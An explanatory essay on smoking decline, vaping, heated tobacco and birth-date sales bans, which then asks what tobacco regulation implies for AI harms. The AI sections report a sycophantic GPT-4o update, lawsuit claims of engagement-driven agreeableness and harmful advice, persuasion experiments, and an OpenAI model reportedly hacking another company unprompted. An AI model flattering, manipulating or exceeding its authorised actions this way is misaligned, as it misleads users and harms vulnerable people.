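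The rapid fall did not last. Daily smoking stayed at 6.8 to 6.9% in the three surveys from 2022/23 to 2024/25, according to PHCC, a New Zealand public health research centre. The New Zealand Ministry of Health's *Smoking and vaping* (2026) reports that daily smoking then fell to 5.9% in 2025/26.

Critics of Beaglehole's paper dismissed the steep fall as a brief decline and credited ordinary tobacco control. Selya replies that the critics can't explain why older measures would suddenly work better in 2018, and that any decline must flatten as it nears zero. The first point is strong, since a tax that rises steadily should produce a fairly steady decline. The second is weaker, because a constant percentage decline shrinks in percentage points as smoking gets rarer, but it doesn't stop for two years at 6.8%. The steepest fall came during the pandemic, which may have affected both smoking and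 who answered the survey.

The ministry's latest survey found that 6.3% of adults in 2025/26 vaped daily and had given up smoking. Daily smoking had fallen by 8.6 percentage points since about 2016. If all of those vapers had smoked daily in 2016 and quit only because of vaping, switching would account for nearly three-quarters of the fall. This is only a rough guide, because some would have quit anyway, and the 6.3% leaves out people who switched to vapes and later gave those up too.

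*Do the differing vaping and smoking trends in Australia and New Zealand* (Mendelsohn, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2025) compared New Zealand with Australia, which has similar tobacco policies but strict limits on vapes. Daily smoking fell by 10% a year in New Zealand, from 14.5% to 6.8%, and by 5% a year in Australia, from 12.2% to 8.3%, according to Scoop's *New Zealand’s Bold Policies Slash Smoking Rates Twice As Fast As Australia’s*. In a statement from the University of Queensland (2025), co-author Ron Borland said the conclusion depended on whether vaping was causing New Zealand's fall.

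Newer figures weaken the comparison. The AIHW reports that by 2025 Australia's smoking rate had dropped to 5.6%, while daily vaping there barely changed, at 3.6%. Since 2016 smoking has fallen by 54% in Australia and 59% in New Zealand, a much smaller gap than earlier figures showed. The Australian survey may overstate the recent fall, but the comparison changed too much with two more years of data to settle the argument.

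A country can reach a low smoking rate without vapes. Simon Chapman points out that 45 countries have rates below 10%, and that New Zealand is the only one with liberal access to vapes. But smoking was never common in some countries, so a low rate doesn't show that smoking fell quickly. Vapes probably caused a substantial part of New Zealand's fall, given the trial results, the timing and the number of ex-smokers who vape.

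Nicotine use has fallen much less than smoking. At least 15% of adults use nicotine every day, compared with the 16.4% who smoked daily in 2011/12, when few people vaped. The 15% figure adds daily smokers to daily vapers and subtracts the 1.8% of adults who vape daily and also smoke. Because vapes don't burn tobacco, the shift from smoking to vaping should still prevent many deaths.

### Japan and Sweden

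Japan's experience suggests that products other than vapes can also replace cigarettes. Japan prohibits liquid e-cigarettes but allows heated tobacco, according to *An analysis of e-cigarette policy action, inaction and industry influence*. Heated tobacco devices warm a stick of tobacco without burning it. Japanese cigarette sales had been falling slowly before these devices spread across the country in 2016, then dropped by more than a third in about four years. No large new tobacco policy explains such a sudden change. But the drop in sales doesn't show that the number of smokers fell as much, because many people who bought the devices kept smoking some cigarettes.

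Sweden has one of the lowest smoking rates in Europe, and many Swedish men use snus, a moist tobacco placed under the lip. The switch from cigarettes to snus took decades, so Sweden is a better example of a low smoking rate than of a fast decline. Smoking also fell to a low level among Swedish women, few of whom used snus until recently, so taxes, laws and customs must have caused much of the decline.

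### New young users

The main objection to vapes is that they attract young people who would never have smoked. In New Zealand, 25.7% of people aged 18 to 24 vape daily, according to Xinhua's *New Zealand daily smoking rate falls below 6 pct for 1st time* (2026). Most daily vapers aged 15 to 17 have never been smokers. CIDRAP's *Tobacco use among US adults, 2023-2024* reports that 14.8% of Americans aged 18 to 24 vape, more than four times the share who smoke.

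A stronger version of the objection is that vaping leads young people to smoke. Researchers in Australia and New Zealand extended the pre-vaping trend in smoking among 14- and 15-year-olds and projected that 1.8% would smoke regularly in 2023. About 3% did, according to the University of Auckland's *Vaping a gateway to smoking, study shows* (2025). A later analysis, described by SEATCA, a South-East Asian tobacco-control group, estimated that regular smoking in 2024 was higher than expected by 20 students per 1,000 among Māori, 15 among Pacific students and 13 among Europeans.

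This evidence does not show that vaping was responsible. The researchers treated 2010 as the start of the vaping era, but even in 2015 only 1.1% of students vaped daily. They got similar results with starting years from 2008 to 2018, so the analysis does not show when the decline slowed. They also found no significant change in the trend for daily smoking.

Youth smoking did not rise as vaping spread, as it should have if vaping led many young people to smoke. Only 0.3% of New Zealanders aged 15 to 17 now smoke daily. In the United States, Levy and colleagues estimated that vaping had cut smoking among 18-to-24-year-olds by roughly 43 to 53% by 2018. They compared smoking rates in two national surveys with what their model projected without vaping. For the years before vaping spread, the model's projected declines for this age group were between those recorded in the two surveys. The objection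 that vapes create new nicotine users is therefore much better supported than the claim that they create many new smokers.

### Banning sales by date of birth

Some governments have tried to end smoking by banning cigarette sales to anyone born after a set date. The minimum age then rises by a year every year, and adults who can already buy cigarettes keep that right.

New Zealand passed the first national law of this kind in 2022. It would have covered anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, cut the nicotine in cigarettes to a very low level and closed about nine-tenths of the shops that sold them. A new government repealed these measures in early 2024, before any of them took effect, so there are no results to study. *Are we there yet?* (Ball, Hoek and colleagues, 2025) reviews the country's goal, set in 2011, of being nearly smoke-free by 2025, which it missed. *The good news about smoking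 cessation* (University of Auckland, 2025) argues that critics of the repeal give too much weight to legislation and too little to falling smoking rates. The pause in the decline began in 2022/23, before the repeal, so the repeal can't have started it.

The Maldives has had a tobacco ban since November 2025 for people born on or after 1 January 2007. One year is too short to see much effect on adult smoking.

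The United Kingdom's law received royal assent in April 2026 (Partridge, *Tobacco & Vapes Bill receives Royal Assent*, 2026). From the start of 2027, shops may not sell tobacco, cigarette papers or herbal cigarettes to anyone born in 2009 or later, and adults may not buy these products for them. Shopkeepers will only have to check whether a customer was born before 2009 (Department of Health and Social Care, *Selling tobacco, herbal smoking products and cigarette papers*, 2026). Vapes have a fixed minimum age of 18, so young adults will still have a legal source of nicotine (Department of Health and Social Care, *Under-18 sales ban extended to nicotine products and all vapes*, 2026).

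The nearest measure with direct evidence is raising the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21, which several American states did before the federal government. One study in Aziz and colleagues' review found less cigarette use among young adults afterwards.

Even a perfect birth-date ban would work slowly. Suppose British smokers quit and die at the American rates for 2014–2019, and 7.2% of each new generation would otherwise smoke, the current share among 18-to-24-year-olds. Starting from 9.8%, the same model gives these results:

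| Adults who smoke | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Without the ban | 6.2% | 3.3% |
| With a ban that nobody evades | 5.3% | 1.5% |

The ban would lower the smoking rate by less than 1 percentage point in its first decade, but would more than halve the number of smokers after thirty years. Illegal sales would reduce that benefit, and Australia's black market shows how large those sales can become.

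## Does the slow response to smoking predict a slow response to AI?

The slow response to smoking predicts a slow response to only some AI products. Much of the delay with cigarettes came from diseases that took decades to appear, whereas some of the harms people now blame on chatbots appeared within months. But as with cigarettes, people like AI products, companies profit from them, and new designs can get around old rules, all of which cause delay. Smoking is a poor guide to AI harms that nobody can reverse.

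### Graham's argument

The essayist and investor Paul Graham made the pessimistic case in 2010, twelve years before ChatGPT. His argument has five steps:

1. Technological progress makes things do more of what people want. It gives us better solar cells, but it also turns opium into heroin and makes games and websites harder to leave.
2. Societies eventually develop "antibodies" to addictive new things. As people learned that smoking was dangerous, customs changed, and laws followed.
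3. With cigarettes this took "on the order of 100 years".
4. Addictive products now appear faster, and existing ones become more addictive while people are using them. He had avoided most addictions, but the internet caught him this way.
5. Unless customs also change faster, they will protect people less and less, and individuals will have to work out for themselves what to avoid.

The whole response to smoking took about 100 years. The first national cigarette brand appeared in 1913, and Congress gave the FDA authority over cigarettes in 2009. But there was no good proof of harm for the first 37 of those years, and smoking had already halved by 2009. If a product harms people quickly and visibly, the response could come much sooner.

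The fifth step, relying on individual caution, is a weak remedy. Graham expected people to rely on it because he thought bans often do more harm than good. When Americans did this with smoking after 1964, the better educated cut down first. Individual caution would probably protect people from AI just as unequally.

One objection is that the argument overlooks that making a product more addictive should get harder once designers have found the easy improvements. Cigarettes seem to fit this pattern. The largest step was probably a curing method from the 1830s that made the smoke mild enough to inhale, and later engineering mostly brought refinements.

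This objection is reasonable, but a product that stops becoming more addictive can still do great harm, as cigarettes did for most of the twentieth century. An AI system trained or tuned to increase a measured quantity, such as time spent, can also test many variations automatically and adjust to each user. Nobody knows how soon such a system will stop finding ways to increase that quantity.

### How the speeds compare

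Suppose, purely for illustration, that society needs L years to respond to each new form of a product. The product changes form every T years, and each change makes the old response useless. Then:

share of the time people are protected = 1 − L ÷ T

If L is longer than T, people are never protected, because each response arrives after the product has changed again.

| Time to respond (L) | Time between changes (T) | Share of the time protected |
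|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 100 years | 50% |
| 5 years | 10 years | 50% |
| 5 years | 6 years | 17% |
| 5 years | 1 year | None |
| 3 months | 1 year | 75% |

The speed of society's response matters only relative to how fast products change. A society that responds to AI ten times as fast as it did to cigarettes gains nothing if products also change ten times as fast.

AI products do change quickly. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, in about a year. That is about one every 2.4 months, far too often for any legislature to keep up.

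But most rules still work after most updates. If a law requires a chatbot to remind teenagers to take breaks, the reminder can work just as well after an update. T should therefore measure the time until a change gets round a particular rule, which depends on how legislators write the rule. Tobacco taxes applied equally to plain, filtered and "light" cigarettes, but official advice to choose low-tar brands failed because companies designed cigarettes to give low tar readings on the smoking machine.

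### Rules that survive a redesign

Governments can escape this race by regulating the seller's incentives instead of the product's current form. In a reply to Graham, the writer Scott Berkun argued that the problem was ethics, not technology, because start-ups want their products to be addictive so they can profit. If that is right, a rule that makes addictive design unprofitable should keep working when the design changes.

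Legal liability is one such rule. Suppose a redesign earns a company an extra $2 a year per user, but each year it injures one user in 10,000, and a court would award each injured person $50,000. The expected cost is $5 per user, so the company loses money on the redesign. Regulators don't need to know in advance what the redesign will be. But if only one injured user in five wins in court, the expected cost falls to $1 and the redesign is profitable. Smokers sued for decades and lost, so until the 1990s liability hardly affected how companies designed cigarettes.

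Such a rule could protect people even if, as in the earlier illustration, the product changes every year. If courts take 5 years to establish liability, people are protected for 15 of the next 20 years, or 75% of the time. A rule about one form of the product that also takes 5 years never protects anyone, because that form has been replaced by then. Liability is therefore better even if it prevents only half the harm while it applies. But if a company or regulator can correct each new form within three months, the narrow rule is better, because it also protects people 75% of the time and prevents all of the harm during that time.

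Incentive rules can fail too. If a government taxed long sessions with a chatbot, a company could encourage users to have many short ones. Liability avoids this problem because it depends on the injury itself, but courts then have to decide what caused the injury, which took a long time with cigarettes.

### Lawsuits are starting sooner

American states have begun to sue much earlier in the life of each product.

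| Product | National launch | First wave of state lawsuits | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern cigarettes | 1913 | 1994–1998 | About 80 years |
| Instagram | 2010 | 2023 | 13 years |
| ChatGPT | 2022 | 2026 | Less than 4 years |

Three cases chosen with hindsight don't establish a trend, and a lawsuit is only the start of a response. Still, the 80-year gap for cigarettes doesn't imply a similar gap for AI, because state lawyers had the tobacco cases to learn from.

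The Instagram case is relevant to AI because social media feeds are AI optimizers. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026), nearly every state joined an investigation in November 2021, and many sued Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, in October 2023. The states accused Meta of knowingly designing features that addict children. Bansal and Hendrix report in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026) that Meta settled in August 2026, less than ten days into a trial, without admitting wrongdoing.

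Meta will pay between $12.2 billion and $17.1 billion under a deal that the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Announces Historic Settlement with Meta Platforms Inc* (2026) calls the largest state consumer protection settlement apart from the tobacco settlements of the 1990s. Teenagers aged 13 to 17 will be limited to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, with compulsory pauses and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. A judge approved the deal the day it was announced and gave Meta six months to make the changes, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

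The two-hour limit should survive redesigns of the feed because it applies to time spent. It is also compulsory, unlike "Take a Break", Meta's earlier feature for nudging teenagers to close the app. The states had alleged that hardly any teenagers used that feature, according to OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026).

However, the settlement covers only one company. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) warned that teenagers who face limits on one app "simply move to another". Meta has an interest in seeing its rivals restricted, but partial bans on tobacco advertising failed for a similar reason. To address this, the settlement links part of Meta's payment to whether TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube accept similar terms. If they do, the limit becomes one hour on each platform, so a teenager who used all five apps could still spend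 five hours a day on them.

The evidence that social media causes harm is also weaker than it was for cigarettes. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google were negligent in designing features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, and both companies appealed. But as Scientific American (2026) reports, some research finds that young people who use social media in moderation have higher well-being than those who don't use it at all, and no such result exists for moderate smoking. A faster response has to rely on less evidence, so it is more likely to be wrong.

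### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. They accuse the company of making ChatGPT overly agreeable and able to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and spend more time with it, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They also say the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to harm themselves or others. No court has ruled on these claims.

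OpenAI replies that it has built safeguards for teenagers, including break reminders. It also says that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average (Marc Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). An average can hide a vulnerable minority. If 95% of teenagers spent 10 minutes a day and 5% spent 100 minutes, the average would be 14.5 minutes.

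Some states had already passed laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026, about three years after ChatGPT's release. Both require operators to tell users they are talking to a machine and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. California also requires a reminder at least every three hours for users the operator knows are minors. Three years is short by the standard of cigarettes, but the first cigarette warnings came only two years after the 1964 report and did little, and nobody yet knows whether the chatbot laws reduce harm.

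### A flattering chatbot withdrawn within days

OpenAI corrected one fault in GPT-4o much faster than any legislature could have. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company had seen the problem by Sunday 27 April, and late that night it changed the model's instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

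The fault came from the way the company trains its models. The model writes responses, the training system scores them by several measures, and the model becomes more likely to write the kinds of response that score high. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new measure. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together reduced the influence of the main measure, which had been limiting flattery.

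The whole episode lasted about five days, from first release to full withdrawal. A cigarette company could not have replaced every smoker's cigarettes that quickly. If the AI company corrected every fault in five days, with a major update every 73 days, the earlier formula gives 1 − 5 ÷ 73, so people would be protected 93% of the time.

But the episode also resembles the history of cigarettes, because in both cases the product pleased people immediately but could harm them later. Smokers liked mild smoke, and the small number of users who tried OpenAI's update before its release seemed to like it too. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released the update anyway because of the users' response. It had no test for flattery in its release process.

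The flattery was also sudden and obvious. A slow drift toward flattery over ten updates would have been harder to notice, especially if users' ratings kept improving. And a company's ability to correct its product helps only if the company wants to correct it. Philip Morris kept selling its "light" cigarettes even after it knew that smokers got no less tar from them. The October 2026 lawsuits allege that agreeableness was deliberately chosen to increase use. If that is true, withdrawing one update did not remove the incentive to make the product agreeable.

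### Can AI exploit human weaknesses?

Unlike a cigarette, a chatbot can adapt what it says to each person. Persuasion experiments are the best evidence of how much influence this gives it, but they are only indirect evidence about addiction, because a chatbot can keep people talking without changing their opinions.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, arranged 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. AI systems and human persuaders each tried to change people's minds about British policies. AI moved opinion 6 percentage points further than elite debaters, including four world champions. In another test, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with people who had talked about something else, those who had talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave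 7 pence more.

The researchers also tested two ways of reducing AI's advantage, and limiting the AI worked better than training people. They gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a tool that showed how the AI would have answered in their place. Their improvement was small enough to be chance, and AI stayed 4.1 points ahead. Then the researchers made the AI write short replies at human speed, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

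AI seems to persuade mainly by making many factual claims quickly. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could hardly tell who was giving them false information. A company could exploit this weakness, though the same speed lets an honest system teach people a great deal.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

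AI also has less influence when it can't choose the subject. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some of 3,160 participants a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly. Chatbots can't force people into such conversations, so short experiments probably exaggerate the danger to politics.

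Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, arguing that nobody has found evidence of powerful AI persuasion outside experiments. Simon (2026) thinks, in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, that turning AI's persuasive ability into real influence may be hard. They may be right, but an ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, so it would miss a 1-point shift, which could decide a close election.

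For now, this evidence suggests that covert persuasion by AI is less dangerous than many people feared. It does not show whether people who choose to talk to an AI companion for hours a day find it hard to give up. To find out, researchers would need to follow users for months and compare versions of a chatbot that differ in how strongly they are designed to keep people talking.

### Which smoking measures could work for AI?

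AI policy needs a different aim from smoking policy. A fall in smoking is almost always good for health, but a fall in AI use might mean that fewer people get useful help. Governments therefore need measures that reduce only harmful use, which is harder than reducing all use.

| Smoking measure | Possible AI counterpart | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco tax | A charge on companies for each hour of use | It discourages useful hours too |
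| Pack warning | A message before a conversation | Users may stop noticing it |
| Smoke-free law | Blocks at night or in school hours | Users can move to another app |
| Advertising ban | Limits on notifications that draw users back | Some notifications are useful |
| Limit on nicotine | Limits on flattery, or on the speed and length of replies | The product may become less useful |
| Minimum age | Age checks | Children evade them, and adults lose privacy |
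| Help with quitting | Tools for setting one's own limits | Few people may use them |

Raising prices is the measure with the best evidence for reducing smoking, but it transfers poorly to AI. Many chatbots and social media apps are free, so a tax would deter users only if companies began to charge. A tax on each hour of use could still change the companies' incentives. If an app earned 10 cents an hour from advertising and paid 12 cents in tax, its owner would lose money by keeping people on it longer. But the tax would be the same for an hour of mathematics lessons as for an hour of flattery, so it wouldn't target harmful use.

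Warnings may work better for AI than for cigarettes. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked to a chatbot instructed to change their political views. Some first read a short warning that such systems can persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in opinion by 48% (margin of error 37% to 59%), or about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Revealing which side the chatbot would take made no clear further difference.

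People were randomly assigned to see the warning, so this is stronger evidence than most studies of cigarette packs can provide. But resisting an argument is easier than giving up a habit, and people read the warning only once, just before one conversation. They might ignore it after seeing it a hundred times, as many smokers ignored the small text on packs.

The effect of a warning depends on the subject. *Just the Facts* (2026) found that telling participants an AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect of its conversations arguing against conspiracy theories. Belief in the theories still fell by about 9 points. People may discount one-sided political arguments after a warning but still respond to good evidence, which would be ideal. The experiments also used different wording, so the subject may not fully explain the difference.

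People can use one AI system to check another, whereas cigarettes offered no defence against other cigarettes. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports on 3,996 Americans who discussed a conspiracy theory with an AI. The AI could raise their belief in the theory as well as lower it, but later corrections reversed the rise. Instructing the AI to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. A company can give this instruction to every copy of its model at once, but people who run their own copy can remove it. The instruction therefore protects best where most people use a few large services.

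Limits on how AI is designed are the closest counterpart to cutting the nicotine in cigarettes, which no country has yet tried nationally. The experiment with slower, shorter replies shows that such a limit can remove AI's advantage in persuasion. But applying it to every conversation would also slow down students, programmers and patients. A narrower rule could require companies to test for flattery before each release, which OpenAI promised to do after April 2025.

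### Does slow adoption give society time?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades. A laboratory may invent a capability quickly, but companies have to build it into products, and people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories, for example, took decades to reorganise around electric motors. On this view, society has time to respond because most harm depends on how widely people use a system rather than on what it can do in a laboratory.

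That argument is persuasive for hospitals, courts and power stations, where mistakes can be serious and existing rules slow adoption, but much less so for chatbots, which need no new building, equipment or training. Cigarettes took about half a century to dominate American tobacco sales, while ChatGPT reached 500 million weekly users in under two and a half years.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, argues that a given AI capability becomes harder to restrict as computing gets cheaper and more developers learn to build it. It therefore recommends that societies prepare to avoid harmful uses, defend against them and repair the damage. For political persuasion, that could mean restricting who may use AI in campaigns, warning voters, and correcting false claims afterwards.

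This is a good answer to Graham, since it treats adaptation as something governments can plan and pay for instead of waiting for customs to change. Smoking supports the idea, because most individual measures changed behaviour within about two years of adoption. But American officials had good evidence by 1964 and several workable measures, and companies, growers and smokers still held back strong laws for decades. The AI industry also has political influence, and its products, unlike cigarettes, bring large benefits that voters would not want to lose.

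### Learning from irreversible harm

Societies learned how to respond to smoking largely from the deaths it caused. Those deaths were irreversible, but countries could still gather evidence, pass laws and change their habits. Societies can learn from harm in this way only if they are still able to act afterwards.

Suppose, again purely for illustration, that a technology carries a 2% chance each year of an irreversible disaster until society controls it. If that takes 50 years, the chance of avoiding disaster is 0.98^50, or 36%. If it takes 5 years, the chance is 90%. Responding faster helps a great deal, but it still leaves a 10% chance of a disaster that later improvements can't undo. To reduce the risk further, society has to act before the harm occurs.

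Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual version of this danger in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes and take part. If AI replaces people in more of these roles, institutions may have less reason to respond to human needs, even if no AI system rebels. No single step has to look like a disaster, and by the time people object, they may have lost the influence they need to reverse the change.

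Voters, owners and courts could keep control even if machines do most of the work, and nobody has shown that they will lose it. But the decline of smoking is less reassuring on this point than on others. As Americans quit, more voters were willing to accept strong laws on smoking, whereas fewer may be willing to restrict AI if people come to depend on it more each year.

Some harm from AI also doesn't depend on human weakness. In August 2026 the Alabama Attorney General announced an investigation into how an OpenAI model came to hack another American AI company unprompted. This kind of harm calls for testing and security before release, since warnings, time limits and customs would do nothing to prevent it.

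Some of the October lawsuits similarly seek to restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless someone can demonstrate that the models are aligned with human values, Xinhua reports. This would reverse the burden of proof used for cigarettes, whose critics had to prove harm before governments acted. One objection is that no agreed test of alignment exists, so the restriction could last indefinitely and delay useful systems.

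American tobacco law offers a limited precedent for regulating AI. Since 2009, companies have generally needed the FDA's permission to sell a new tobacco product, but the rule has been hard to enforce. In 2024 the Minnesota Attorney General asked more than 5,000 tobacco distributors and retailers to stop selling unauthorised flavoured products. Copies of an AI model are easier to hide and move than vapes, so a similar rule for AI would work best if it applied before a company trained or released the model.
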